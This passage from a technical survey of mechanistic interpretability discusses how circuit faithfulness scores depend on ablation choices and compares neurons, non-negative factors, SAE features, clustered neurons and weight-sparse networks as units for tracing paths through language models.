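
All these scores depend on what replaces the ablated activity. For the factor (2, 1, 0) on the input (1, 1), four reasonable choices give four different answers:

| Ablated coefficients take | Baseline m(∅) | Sufficiency F | Necessity N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Their mean over the three inputs | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Their values on (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
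| Their values on (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row is correct. The factor has the same coefficient on (1, 0) as on (1, 1), so swapping it changes nothing. It is the only thing that differs between (0, 1) and (1, 1), so resampling attributes the whole difference in output to it. Resampling therefore tests what differs between two particular inputs, while zero ablation also removes what they share.

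If the replacement input gives the same score as the original, the denominator is zero and the normalized scores are undefined. A tiny denominator turns small differences into huge percentages. The software that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* marks the normalized score as invalid if the denominator is too small or has the wrong sign.

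*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that choosing between zero ablation and resampling can change which circuit is correct. The paper used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the algorithm is known. One of the models computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. In this model, a connection from the input to an attention head carries useful information about token positions that is the same for every text. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on such models because earlier researchers scored them against the zero-ablation circuit. All three scored perfectly against the resampling circuit.

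Miller and colleagues also retested the IOI circuit for GPT-2 Small, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below zero. Even with a fixed procedure, scores varied greatly between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

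The circuit's percentage of the full model's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 4 and 1. Dividing the average scores gives 122%, while averaging the two percentages gives 550%. The IOI circuit's original score came from the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages with the second.

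Some findings depend less on the choice of intervention. Li and Subramani repeated their comparison of circuits with mean instead of zero ablation and reached the same conclusions. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which tests whole paths, found that in GPT-2 Small, replacing a path's values with those from another input worked better than ablating the path. It found no significant difference in Qwen-2.5.

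Cluster resampling chooses replacement values more carefully than ordinary resampling. It comes from a prototype debugger for a four-layer, character-level language model, with SAE features as the units. The debugger searches the training text for tokens on which the kept features have values similar to their current ones. It takes the omitted features' values from those tokens and averages the results over several draws. On very short texts, this method found smaller circuits than zero ablation or ordinary resampling did.

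Smaller circuits are easier to read, but they are smaller partly because the kept features are allowed to predict the omitted ones. Suppose factor A produces the output and factor B has no effect, but the two always occur together. If we keep only B, cluster resampling finds tokens that contain B, and these contain A as well. The output is then correct, so B appears sufficient. A path that passes this test carries enough information to predict the output, but the network may not use that information. Removing B while keeping A would show that B has no effect.

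### What can go wrong when the units are factors

Suppose we had fitted only one factor, (2, 1, 0), to the example's first layer. On the input (1, 1) its coefficient is 1.2, so it accounts for (2.4, 1.2, 0) of the activations (2, 2, 2), leaving an error of (−0.4, 0.8, 2). If we keep the error when testing the path, the activations are unchanged, the output is still 4, and the path appears perfectly sufficient. But the error contains the other factor, which the path omits. The path alone gives an output of 1.6, and the error alone gives 0.8. These do not add up to 4, so the path and the error also interact.

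The same problem arises with the error nodes in attribution graphs. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of its flow comes from error nodes.

Removing a factor can also create activations that the network could never produce. On the input (1, −1), the first layer's activations are (2, 0, 0), and the factor (2, 1, 0) has a coefficient of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times the factor leaves (0.4, −0.8, 0), but a ReLU neuron's activation cannot be negative. The next layer never received such a value in training, so its response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Setting the negative value to zero would avoid this, but would also change the error.

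*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses values from other inputs, partly so that a component only takes values it could really have. This helps less with factors, because a coefficient from another input is realistic by itself but may form a pattern that never occurs when combined with the current input's other factors and error.

Finally, "removing a factor" can mean several things if directions overlap. On the input (1, 1), there are at least three ways to remove (2, 1, 0):

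| Method | Remaining activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the factor's coefficient times its direction | (0, 1, 2) | 1 |
| Project out the direction entirely | (−0.4, 0.8, 2) | 0.8 |
| Delete the direction and fit the activations again | (0, 1.2, 2.4) | 1.6 |

Projection also removes part of the other factor, because the two directions are not at right angles. Refitting lets the other factor grow to replace some of what was removed. Subtraction most closely matches the claim that the activations are a sum of factors, and is probably the best default, but a study has to state which method it used.

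### Two exact factorizations with different paths

These difficulties would remain even with a perfect fit, because the data may not determine the factors. In the example's second layer, the directions (1, t) and (0, 1) fit the three original inputs exactly for any t from 0 to 1. On the input (1, 1), the factor (0, 1) accounts for 2 of the output's 4 if t = 0, and none of it if t = 1.

Keeping both factors gives the right output in both versions, so F = 1 for each. But the necessity of (0, 1) is 0.5 in one version and 0 in the other. Two researchers could therefore draw different paths that each pass their own tests, and the equal outputs would not show which path is right.

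The choice of t also affects tests of a route through an intermediate factor. Removing a first-layer factor changes (p, q) from (2, 2) to (0, 1) and lowers the output from 4 to 1. Restoring the coefficient of (1, t) to its original value of 2 then raises the output to 3 if t = 0, so this factor seems to carry two-thirds of the effect. If t = 1, the same restoration changes the activations to (2, 3) and raises the output to 5, which is higher than it was before the removal.

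New inputs can sometimes decide between the versions, as (3, −3) does in favour of t = 0. Non-negative inputs only narrow the choice. The input (3, 0) gives (p, q) = (4, 3), which rules out t = 1 because (0, 1) would need a coefficient of −1. But q is at least half of p on every non-negative input, so any t from 0 to ½ still fits. We could also set h₂ to zero and leave h₁ and h₃ unchanged, which switches off q without affecting p. This favours t = 0, but h₂ is always the average of h₁ and h₃ on non-negative inputs, so the test relies on a state that these inputs never produce.

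It is therefore safer to state a result in a form that holds for every exact factorization. For every t in the example, the first-layer factors together raise the output from 0 to 4, and p requires both of them.

### Benchmarks for circuits

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, so that researchers could compare methods under the same conditions. It has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Every input comes with a fixed partner that supplies the replacement values. Each method provides circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and MIB plots F against size. The benchmark then summarizes the curve in two ways:

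CPR = ∫₀¹ F(k) dk
CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk,

where k is the proportion of the network in the circuit. A high circuit performance ratio (CPR) means that circuits of many sizes do well at the task. A low circuit-model distance (CMD) means that they behave like the full model.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose we measure F at k = 0, 0.5 and 1 and join the points with straight lines. A method with F = 0, 1 and 1 has a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. A method with F = 0, 1.5 and 1 has a better CPR, 1.0, but a worse CMD, about 0.33, because its middle circuit exceeds the full model's score. This overshoot is a fault if the claim is about what the network does. Both measures give 80% of their weight to circuits that contain at least a fifth of the network, which are too large to explain much.

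In the original comparison, attribution methods and methods that learn which units to mask found the best circuits. A shared task followed later in 2025, with three teams and eight methods. Arad and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the most effective improvements were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner, which scores sets of attention heads together instead of one head at a time. On MIB's public test data, a single run without tuning produced circuits that scored better than those from Matryoshka Attribution, a recent method, on CMD, necessity and task specificity. JuntaLearner's own developers made this comparison and introduced two of the three measures. They omit CPR from the claim, arguing that it rewards overshoot.

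MIB's circuits consist of whole heads and MLP blocks, which are much coarser than neurons or features, as Arora and colleagues point out. Its rankings may therefore not hold for factors. A separate part of the benchmark tests ways of dividing up a hidden vector. In that part, SAE features were no better than plain neurons at isolating known variables. Researchers could test non-negative factors the same way.

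Benchmarks on ordinary language models cannot compare a circuit with one known to be correct. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) states that there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. It relies on models trained to implement a known program, and only 8 of 30 candidate models passed its checks.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

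A circuit can score well on average and still be a poor description of the task. The study by Li and Subramani, which found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples far more than circuits of neurons, includes a useful control. Removing any large group of units damages a network, so they also ablated a random group with the same number and types of units. Their measure of necessity is

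(accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy.

Circuits of heads and blocks for evaluating Boolean expressions recurred across examples but scored low on this measure, so recurrence is weak evidence that a circuit matters.

They also measured how specific the neuron circuits were to each task. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under one scoring method, and by 26.8 points more under the other. The exception was IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

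The study also tested SAE features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Factors that combine many neurons might be more consistent, but the study did not test them.

The choice of scoring method had a large effect on the circuits. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by less than a quarter. With heads and blocks as units, one method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Such a circuit could therefore reflect the scoring method more than the task.

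### Can sharing across layers hide a step?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that training cross-layer transcoders favors features that skip intermediate steps.

They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

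u₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), u₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1), u₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), u₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer has one neuron, v = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − 1), which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs, with enough pressure to use few features, reproduced both layers perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table, four of them for the four inputs that make the whole expression true. The transcoder therefore computes v directly from the inputs, whereas in the real network v depends on the u neurons, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the calculation. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, did find the second step.

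This happens because training penalizes a feature for being active but adds little penalty when an active feature contributes to more layers. Some versions also penalize the length of the feature's output vectors, but they join the vectors for all layers into one before measuring, so four vectors of length 1 count as √4 = 2 instead of 4. One feature that does the work of several layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for each step.

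The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained single-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. Lange and colleagues examined how Gemma-2-2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The single-layer transcoders contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, so its graph looked like pure memorization. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the model's true circuit, and that the single-layer version could be wrong instead.

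One reader of the online version thought the toy example would be more convincing if it included inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder gave the wrong output, because faithfulness matters only if it affects predictions on new inputs. Lange welcomed the test but replied that two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly and still work differently inside. Another reader tried one of the proposed remedies, penalizing each layer's vector separately, on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how features were spread over the layers.

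The argument only partly applies to shared factors. If we use shared coefficients and stack the toy network's five neurons into one list, NMF with five factors has exactly one perfect solution, apart from scale and order. It has one factor for each u neuron and one for v. This solution keeps the intermediate step because five factors are too few for a lookup table.

With eight factors and a penalty on the coefficients, the shortcut returns. When u₁, u₃ and v are all 1, three separate factors of length 1 need coefficients that add up to 3, but a single factor with the direction (1, 0, 1, 0, 1)/√3 needs only √3 ≈ 1.73. The exact solution with the lowest penalty has one factor for each distinct non-zero pattern of activity, and four of these factors span both layers, like the transcoder's four features for true expressions. Here too, extra layers carry no separate penalty, because a shared coefficient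 counts only once.

With shared directions, each layer has its own coefficients and each coefficient adds to the penalty, so this incentive disappears. But even the five-factor solution does not show that v depends on the u neurons. Testing that requires intervening on the connection between the layers.

### A minimum test for a factor path

A study that claims to have found the path a network uses should include at least the following:

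1. **Held-out inputs.** Fit the directions on one set of inputs, fix them, and solve for the coefficients on another. Report F and N for individual inputs as well as the average, along with the type of ablation and the method of removal.
2. **Random directions of equal size.** Replace each removed factor with a random vector of the same length, and repeat many times. Shuffling the factor's entries among the neurons preserves its sparsity. In a wide layer a random vector may have almost no effect, so removing other factors of similar size is a stricter comparison.
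3. **Several restarts.** Repeat the factorization from different starting points and with slightly different numbers of factors, then trace the path again each time. Report how often it reappears and how much its scores vary.
4. **Separate results for the error.** Run the network with the path alone, the error alone, and both together. If the path works only when the error is present, the factors have missed part of the calculation.
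5. **Interventions on intermediate factors.** For a path from A through B to the output, remove A and restore B to its original value. Then leave A in place and set B to the value it has when A is missing. If the path is right, the first change should bring back the lost output and the second should reproduce the loss.

The last test also works when B carries only part of the effect. In the example network, removing one first-layer factor on the input (1, 1) lowers the output from 4 to 1. Restoring neuron p then raises the output to 3, and setting p to zero with both factors in place lowers it from 4 to 2. By both measures, p carries 2 of the lost 3, and the remaining 1 goes through q.

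## Groups of neurons compared with single neurons

Researchers can trace a path through a network's MLPs using single neurons or groups of neurons, called factors, as units. Single neurons need no fitting and leave no reconstruction error, but many are polysemantic, and one behaviour can involve hundreds of them. Factors are fewer, but researchers have to fit them, and a factor usually has more connections than any of its neurons.

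### The example network as two graphs

We can describe the first layer of the example network with three neurons or with two factors. The second layer computes p = ReLU(h₁ + h₃ − 2) and q = ReLU(h₂), which gives these weights:

| From | To p | To q |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 |
| Factor (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Factor (0, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The neuron graph has three edges and the factor graph has four. Neuron h₂ belongs to both factors, so its connection to q gives each factor an edge to q. If W is the matrix of weights between the layers, the factors' weights are WD, and multiplying by D can replace zeros in W with nonzero values.

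The count changes if the graphs start at the inputs. The neuron graph then has four input edges, because each of the two inputs feeds two neurons. The factor graph has only two, because each factor's coefficient equals one input. Including the edges from p and q to the output, the neuron graph has nine edges and the factor graph has eight.

Using factors in the second layer as well can change the number of edges again. With the directions (1, ½) and (0, 1), both edges to (0, 1) are zero on the input (1, 1), leaving two of the four edges. But removing both first-layer factors lowers the coefficient of (0, 1) from 1 to 0, so a graph that omits the two zero edges would be misleading.

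Changing the units does not change the total effect that a gradient method assigns to a layer. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons, then

Σ_j a_j g_j = Σ_s c_s (d_s·g) + e·g.

On the input (1, 1), each neuron contributes 2 and each factor contributes 3, for a total of 6 either way. (The bias of −2 brings the output down to 4.) A factor graph is therefore smaller only if a few factors account for most of this total and the error e accounts for little.

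### Semi-NMF on the MLPs of language models

Shafran and colleagues have done the most detailed study of non-negative factors in language models. They factorized the MLP activations of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time. They published the work at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026.

Their dataset was small, with only 200 sentences. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote ten for each of 20 concepts they picked from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. They then fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 factors to the activations on these sentences. They kept the largest 1% of entries in each direction, or 5% in GPT-2 Small, which has narrower layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so each of its factors is a group of about 143 neurons.

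A factor with direction d_s adds a combination of its neurons' output vectors v_j to the residual stream:

f_s = W_out d_s = Σ_j D_js v_j,

scaled by its coefficient, where W_out is the MLP's output matrix. An SAE trained on the residual stream learns its directions from scratch, and they need not be ones that the MLP can write. By construction, f_s is a combination of vectors that the MLP does write. This accounts for only one end of an edge, since it gives the factor's effect on the stream but not the earlier activity that produced the factor.

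**Detection.** The first test measured whether factors respond to the concepts they seem to represent. GPT-4o-mini described each factor from the tokens with the highest coefficients. The researchers then generated five sentences that matched the description and five that did not. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the factor's direction and the activations at any token. The score is

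log(average for matching sentences / average for neutral sentences).

More than 75% of the factors scored above zero across the layers and models. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical similarity was about 20 times as high on matching sentences in the first layer and 1.6 times as high in the last. Trends were similar in GPT-2 Small. Scores usually rose with the number of factors, k, but fell in layer 12 of Gemma.

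An input can have a positive cosine similarity with a factor whose coefficient is zero. The example network's directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) share a neuron, so an input that contains only the second factor has a similarity of 0.2 with the first. If that input served as the neutral case, even a perfect factor would score only log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.6. A low score can therefore result from shared neurons even when the description is correct.

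The factors did about as well as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They did better than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences, but these SAEs were at a disadvantage. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and found that they tended either to use too many features at once or to leave many permanently inactive. Semi-NMF may cope better with so little data.

**Steering.** The second test measured whether amplifying a factor moves the model's text towards the factor's concept. The researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that" and added the factor at seven strengths, each with both a positive and a negative sign. They generated eight continuations for each combination, or 112 per factor. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. A factor's score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings for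 its best combination of strength and sign. On a sample of 50 examples, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini's.

The factors beat both types of SAE in every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept. The scores were still low for a scale that goes up to 2:

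| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% of entries | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Largest 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Largest 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The standard deviations were about as large as the averages, so some factors steered the model far better than others.

In later layers, the researchers multiplied f_s by the model's final output matrix and described the tokens whose scores it would raise or lower most, instead of basing the descriptions on the inputs. Steering then tests a prediction that comes from the same vector, so success is less surprising than in the early layers.

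These results show that amplifying a factor can affect the output, but not whether the network relies on the factor at its usual strength or which later factors carry the effect. Shafran and colleagues did not measure edges between layers, so they did not trace a path.

### Neurons that several factors share

Shafran and colleagues also examined which neurons make up related factors. The factors for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved adjacent days, with Thursday's neurons slightly promoting "Wednesday" and Saturday's promoting "Sunday".

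A single neuron from the core indicates little about which day the text mentions, but the Wednesday factor as a whole indicates the day. The experiment also shows that parts of a factor can have different effects. Some neurons in the Wednesday factor promote every day, while others suppress the days other than Wednesday. A graph with one node for Wednesday would hide this difference.

To see whether this pattern is common, the researchers factorized 873 sentences about objects and their parts into 500 factors, then factorized those into 200 broader "parent" factors and linked each parent to its narrower "children". In Llama, 46% of the tokens that the children promoted most were also among the 50 that the parent promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen factors. The figures for Gemma were 37% and 0%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy belongs to the MLP and is not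 an artefact of the method. However, the second factorization fits the parents to reproduce the children, so we would expect parents and children to share more neurons and effects than unrelated factors do.

Older evidence also shows that NMF can miss known structure. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built a bank of 28 edge-detecting filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components, recovered all three properties. With either three or six components, PCA recovered two and NMF recovered none. The test was hard for NMF because these properties vary continuously and are not parts that an image can contain in different amounts. Shafran and colleagues left PCA and ICA out of their steering comparison, citing earlier work that had found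 them weaker than SAEs.

### Tracing single neurons

The case for single neurons comes from Arora and colleagues. They chose the neurons in their subject-verb agreement circuits with relevance patching (RelP), which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

1. Run the model on a sentence x and on a partner x′ with the opposite grammatical number, and record each neuron's activation a.
2. Treat the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the curved part of each activation function as constants, with the values they had on x.
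3. Compute the gradient of the score m, the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, in one backward pass through this simplified model.
4. Give each neuron the score (a(x) − a(x′)) · ∂m/∂a and keep the neurons with the highest scores.
5. Test the circuit in the original model by setting all other MLP neurons to their means.

Llama's activation function is z·σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. If σ(z) is held fixed, the function is a straight line through zero. Each neuron then multiplies the result by a second value that also depends on the layer's input. If the two values are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but the gradient times the value is 6 for each, so the total of 12 counts the product twice. RelP halves the gradient at every such multiplication, so each value gets 3.

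With this rule, the scores measured from zero add up to the same total in each layer. Arora and colleagues prove this for layers without biases, such as Llama's. In the example network, the totals would differ because of the bias.

The usual alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several activation values between a(x′) and a(x). In this study it needed ten backward passes instead of one, and the neuron circuits it found were somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. With RelP, the neuron circuits were about the same size as the SAE circuits.

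The agreement benchmark has four sentence templates, some of which separate the subject from the verb ("The secretaries near the cars have"). For each template, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. Averaged over the four templates, the 200 or so neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The attention heads were not part of these circuits and ran normally, so the neurons account for the MLPs' contribution to this task but not for the whole computation.

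The SAE circuits used features from public SAEs and the reconstruction error. Like earlier work, Arora and colleagues treated the error as a unit that a circuit could include if its score was high enough. Counting units this way favours SAEs, because the error is an entire vector and may contain many features that the SAE missed. Neurons also compared well with SAEs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, quadrupling the number of SAE features made little difference to circuit size.

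The edges were much less sparse than the neurons. The researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can form about 500,000 pairs. They scored each edge by its share of the later neuron's activation, multiplied by that neuron's score. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, or 100 per starting neuron. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20% of 500,000. Even a short list of neurons can therefore produce a graph too large to read easily.

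### From a list of neurons to a few steps

A second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, after the researchers manually excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits. They picked 23 of these 257 neurons with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for "say a capital".

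To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the model works out the state before the capital, but it relies on 23 neurons that people selected and grouped by hand.

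Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping. Their method starts from a finished trace and describes each neuron by two lists of numbers, one for how much each input token contributed to its activation and one for how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. If u and w are the cosine similarities between two neurons' input lists and output lists, with negative values set to zero, the neurons' overall similarity is

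2uw / (u + w),

averaged over the prompts in which both neurons appear. Two neurons are similar only if they respond to the same tokens and push the output the same way. A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into a chosen number of groups.

NMF groups neurons that are active together, even if they have opposite effects on the output. ADAG separates such neurons. With 64 clusters on the capitals questions, almost no cluster contained a pair of neurons with entirely opposite effects. With ordinary k-means on the same lists, about 10% of the pairs within clusters had opposite effects.

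Unlike NMF, ADAG puts each neuron in only one group. In the example network on the input (1, 1), neuron h₁ responds to the first input, h₃ to the second and h₂ to both. The similarity is about 0.83 between h₂ and each of the other two, and zero between h₁ and h₃. With two clusters, ADAG has to assign h₂ to one of them arbitrarily, whereas NMF puts it in both factors.

ADAG's clusters passed some tests on the Dallas question. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting one cluster for capital cities to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other clusters had little effect when removed individually.

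The researchers also studied a prompt about leftover pills, in which a hurried user complains of "ridiculous" advice and the model sometimes gives dangerous advice. When they zeroed the activations of a cluster of 13 neurons that respond to "pills", the share of harmful replies rose from 28% to 88%, though 21% of the replies were incoherent. Doubling the activations of a cluster of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised the share to 90%. As with semi-NMF, steering shows what a group can do, but these groups were found by tracing the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

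### Training a network to have small circuits

The methods above look for simple units in an existing network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead train networks whose neurons have few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

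They trained these transformers on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else set to its mean. Circuits in the sparse networks had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Ablating these small circuits badly damaged performance.

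The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. The nodes include single neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single points where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The first MLP produces two signals. One marks an opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head much later in the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Semi-NMF would need two factors for the second signal, because a coefficient cannot change sign.

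Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list should dilute the average. As they predicted, the complete network closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors. This is stronger evidence than ablation alone, because they used the circuit to correctly predict errors on new inputs.

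Small circuits were not always easy to isolate. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections, and the task uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In more complex tasks, some nodes remained polysemantic.

Weight-sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability, and explaining one does not explain the ordinary network people would use in practice. In preliminary work, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and transferring the change to the ordinary one sharply raised the ordinary network's probability of producing a single quotation mark, so the two networks appear to represent this property in related ways. A similar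 test on a second task had a weaker effect.

### Cost, data, stability and readability

| Unit | What researchers must fit | What determines the units | Same units if repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Nothing | The network | Yes |
| ADAG cluster | A clustering of the traced neurons | The network and the traced prompts | Not guaranteed |
| Semi-NMF factor | One factorization per layer | The network and the recorded inputs | Not guaranteed |
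| SAE feature | Usually one SAE per layer | The network and a large set of texts | Not guaranteed |
| Neuron in a weight-sparse network | A new network | The new network | Yes, in the same trained network |

Neurons take the least computation to start with, but tracing the edges between them can take a lot. RelP scores all the neurons in one backward pass, but the edges require many separate gradient calculations, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their code does these inefficiently. Each layer has to be factorized only once, and there are then far fewer possible edges. Two adjacent layers of Llama have about 205 million pairs of neurons, compared with 10,000 pairs of factors if each layer has 100. But 100 factors in each of Llama's 32 layers could form about five million pairs across all layers. That is ten times as many as the 1,000 neurons that Arora and colleagues selected could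 form, so researchers would need to select factors too.

A concept that never appears in the 200 sentences cannot get its own factor, even if the model has a neuron that detects it. Neurons' scores also depend on the inputs and on the choice of baseline. Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test without partner sentences, using zero as the baseline for each neuron's effect, and neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other units.

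**Stability.** A trained network's neurons stay the same between analyses, but Li and Subramani found that the ones that matter can differ greatly from example to example. Factors could recur more often than single neurons if different examples use different members of the same group, but factors can also change when researchers restart the factorization.

A factor is easy to label because it comes with a list of the tokens on which it is strongest. However, these labels may miss causes much earlier in the text. In the ADAG study, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of Llama, so a description that relies on nearby words could also fail for factors in later layers.

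Counting units can also make factors look simpler than they are. Two Llama factors can involve 286 neurons, more than the entire agreement circuit. A fair comparison, which neither study ran, would test both kinds of unit on the same task and report faithfulness against the number of units, edges and neurons involved. Arora and colleagues suggest that the groups found by Shafran and colleagues would work with their tracing method. A semi-NMF fit with 100 factors leaves a reconstruction error, although Arora and colleagues describe semi-NMF as having none, so the trace would have to include the error as a unit.

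## Attention heads as units, and the signals between them

Because MLPs work on one token at a time, a path from one token to another also has to pass through an attention head. Researchers can treat a head as a unit or as a connection between factors at two tokens.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head's query and key weights, W_Q and W_K, determine which tokens it attends to. For a destination token i and a source token j, they give the score

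S_ij = h_iᵀ W_QᵀW_K h_j / √d_head,

where h is the normalized residual stream and d_head is the width of the head (64 in GPT-2 Small). The softmax function then turns the scores into the attention weights:

α_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik).

The value and output weights, W_V and W_O, determine what the head copies. Suppose the stream at the source token is a sum of factors plus an error, h_j = Σ_s c_sj d_s + e_j. Factor s then adds the vector

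α_ij c_sj W_O W_V d_s

to the stream at the destination. If a later unit has the readout vector r, the factor's edge to it through this head is α_ij c_sj rᵀW_O W_V d_s. The vector that arrives need not resemble any factor in the later layer, so one factor can turn into a mixture of several, with some left over in the reconstruction error.

Many heads mainly copy, meaning they raise the probability of the token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be significantly copying.

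The destination affects the transported vector only through the weight α_ij, which limits what one head can do. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a head attends to "keep" and helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because it copies the same information from "keep" whether the current token is "in" or "at".

### How pairs of factors set the attention pattern

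If the attention weights are held fixed, as in attribution graphs, factors pass through a head as described above, but the trace can't explain why the head attended to one token and not another.

We can substitute factors into the score as well:

S_ij = Σ_s Σ_t c_si c_tj (d_sᵀ W_QᵀW_K d_t) / √d_head + terms with the errors.

Each term involves one factor at the destination and one at the source, and is zero if either is absent. An attention score therefore depends on pairs of factors, as the joint edge for neuron p does in the example network.

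In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Suppose a head at the last token can attend only to "Mary", the first "John" and "store", and the last token contains two factors, each with a coefficient of 1. The "look for a name" factor adds 2 to the score of either name, and the "avoid John" factor subtracts 2 from the score of "John".

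| Factors at the last token | Scores (Mary, John, store) | Attention (Mary, John, store) |
|---|---|---|
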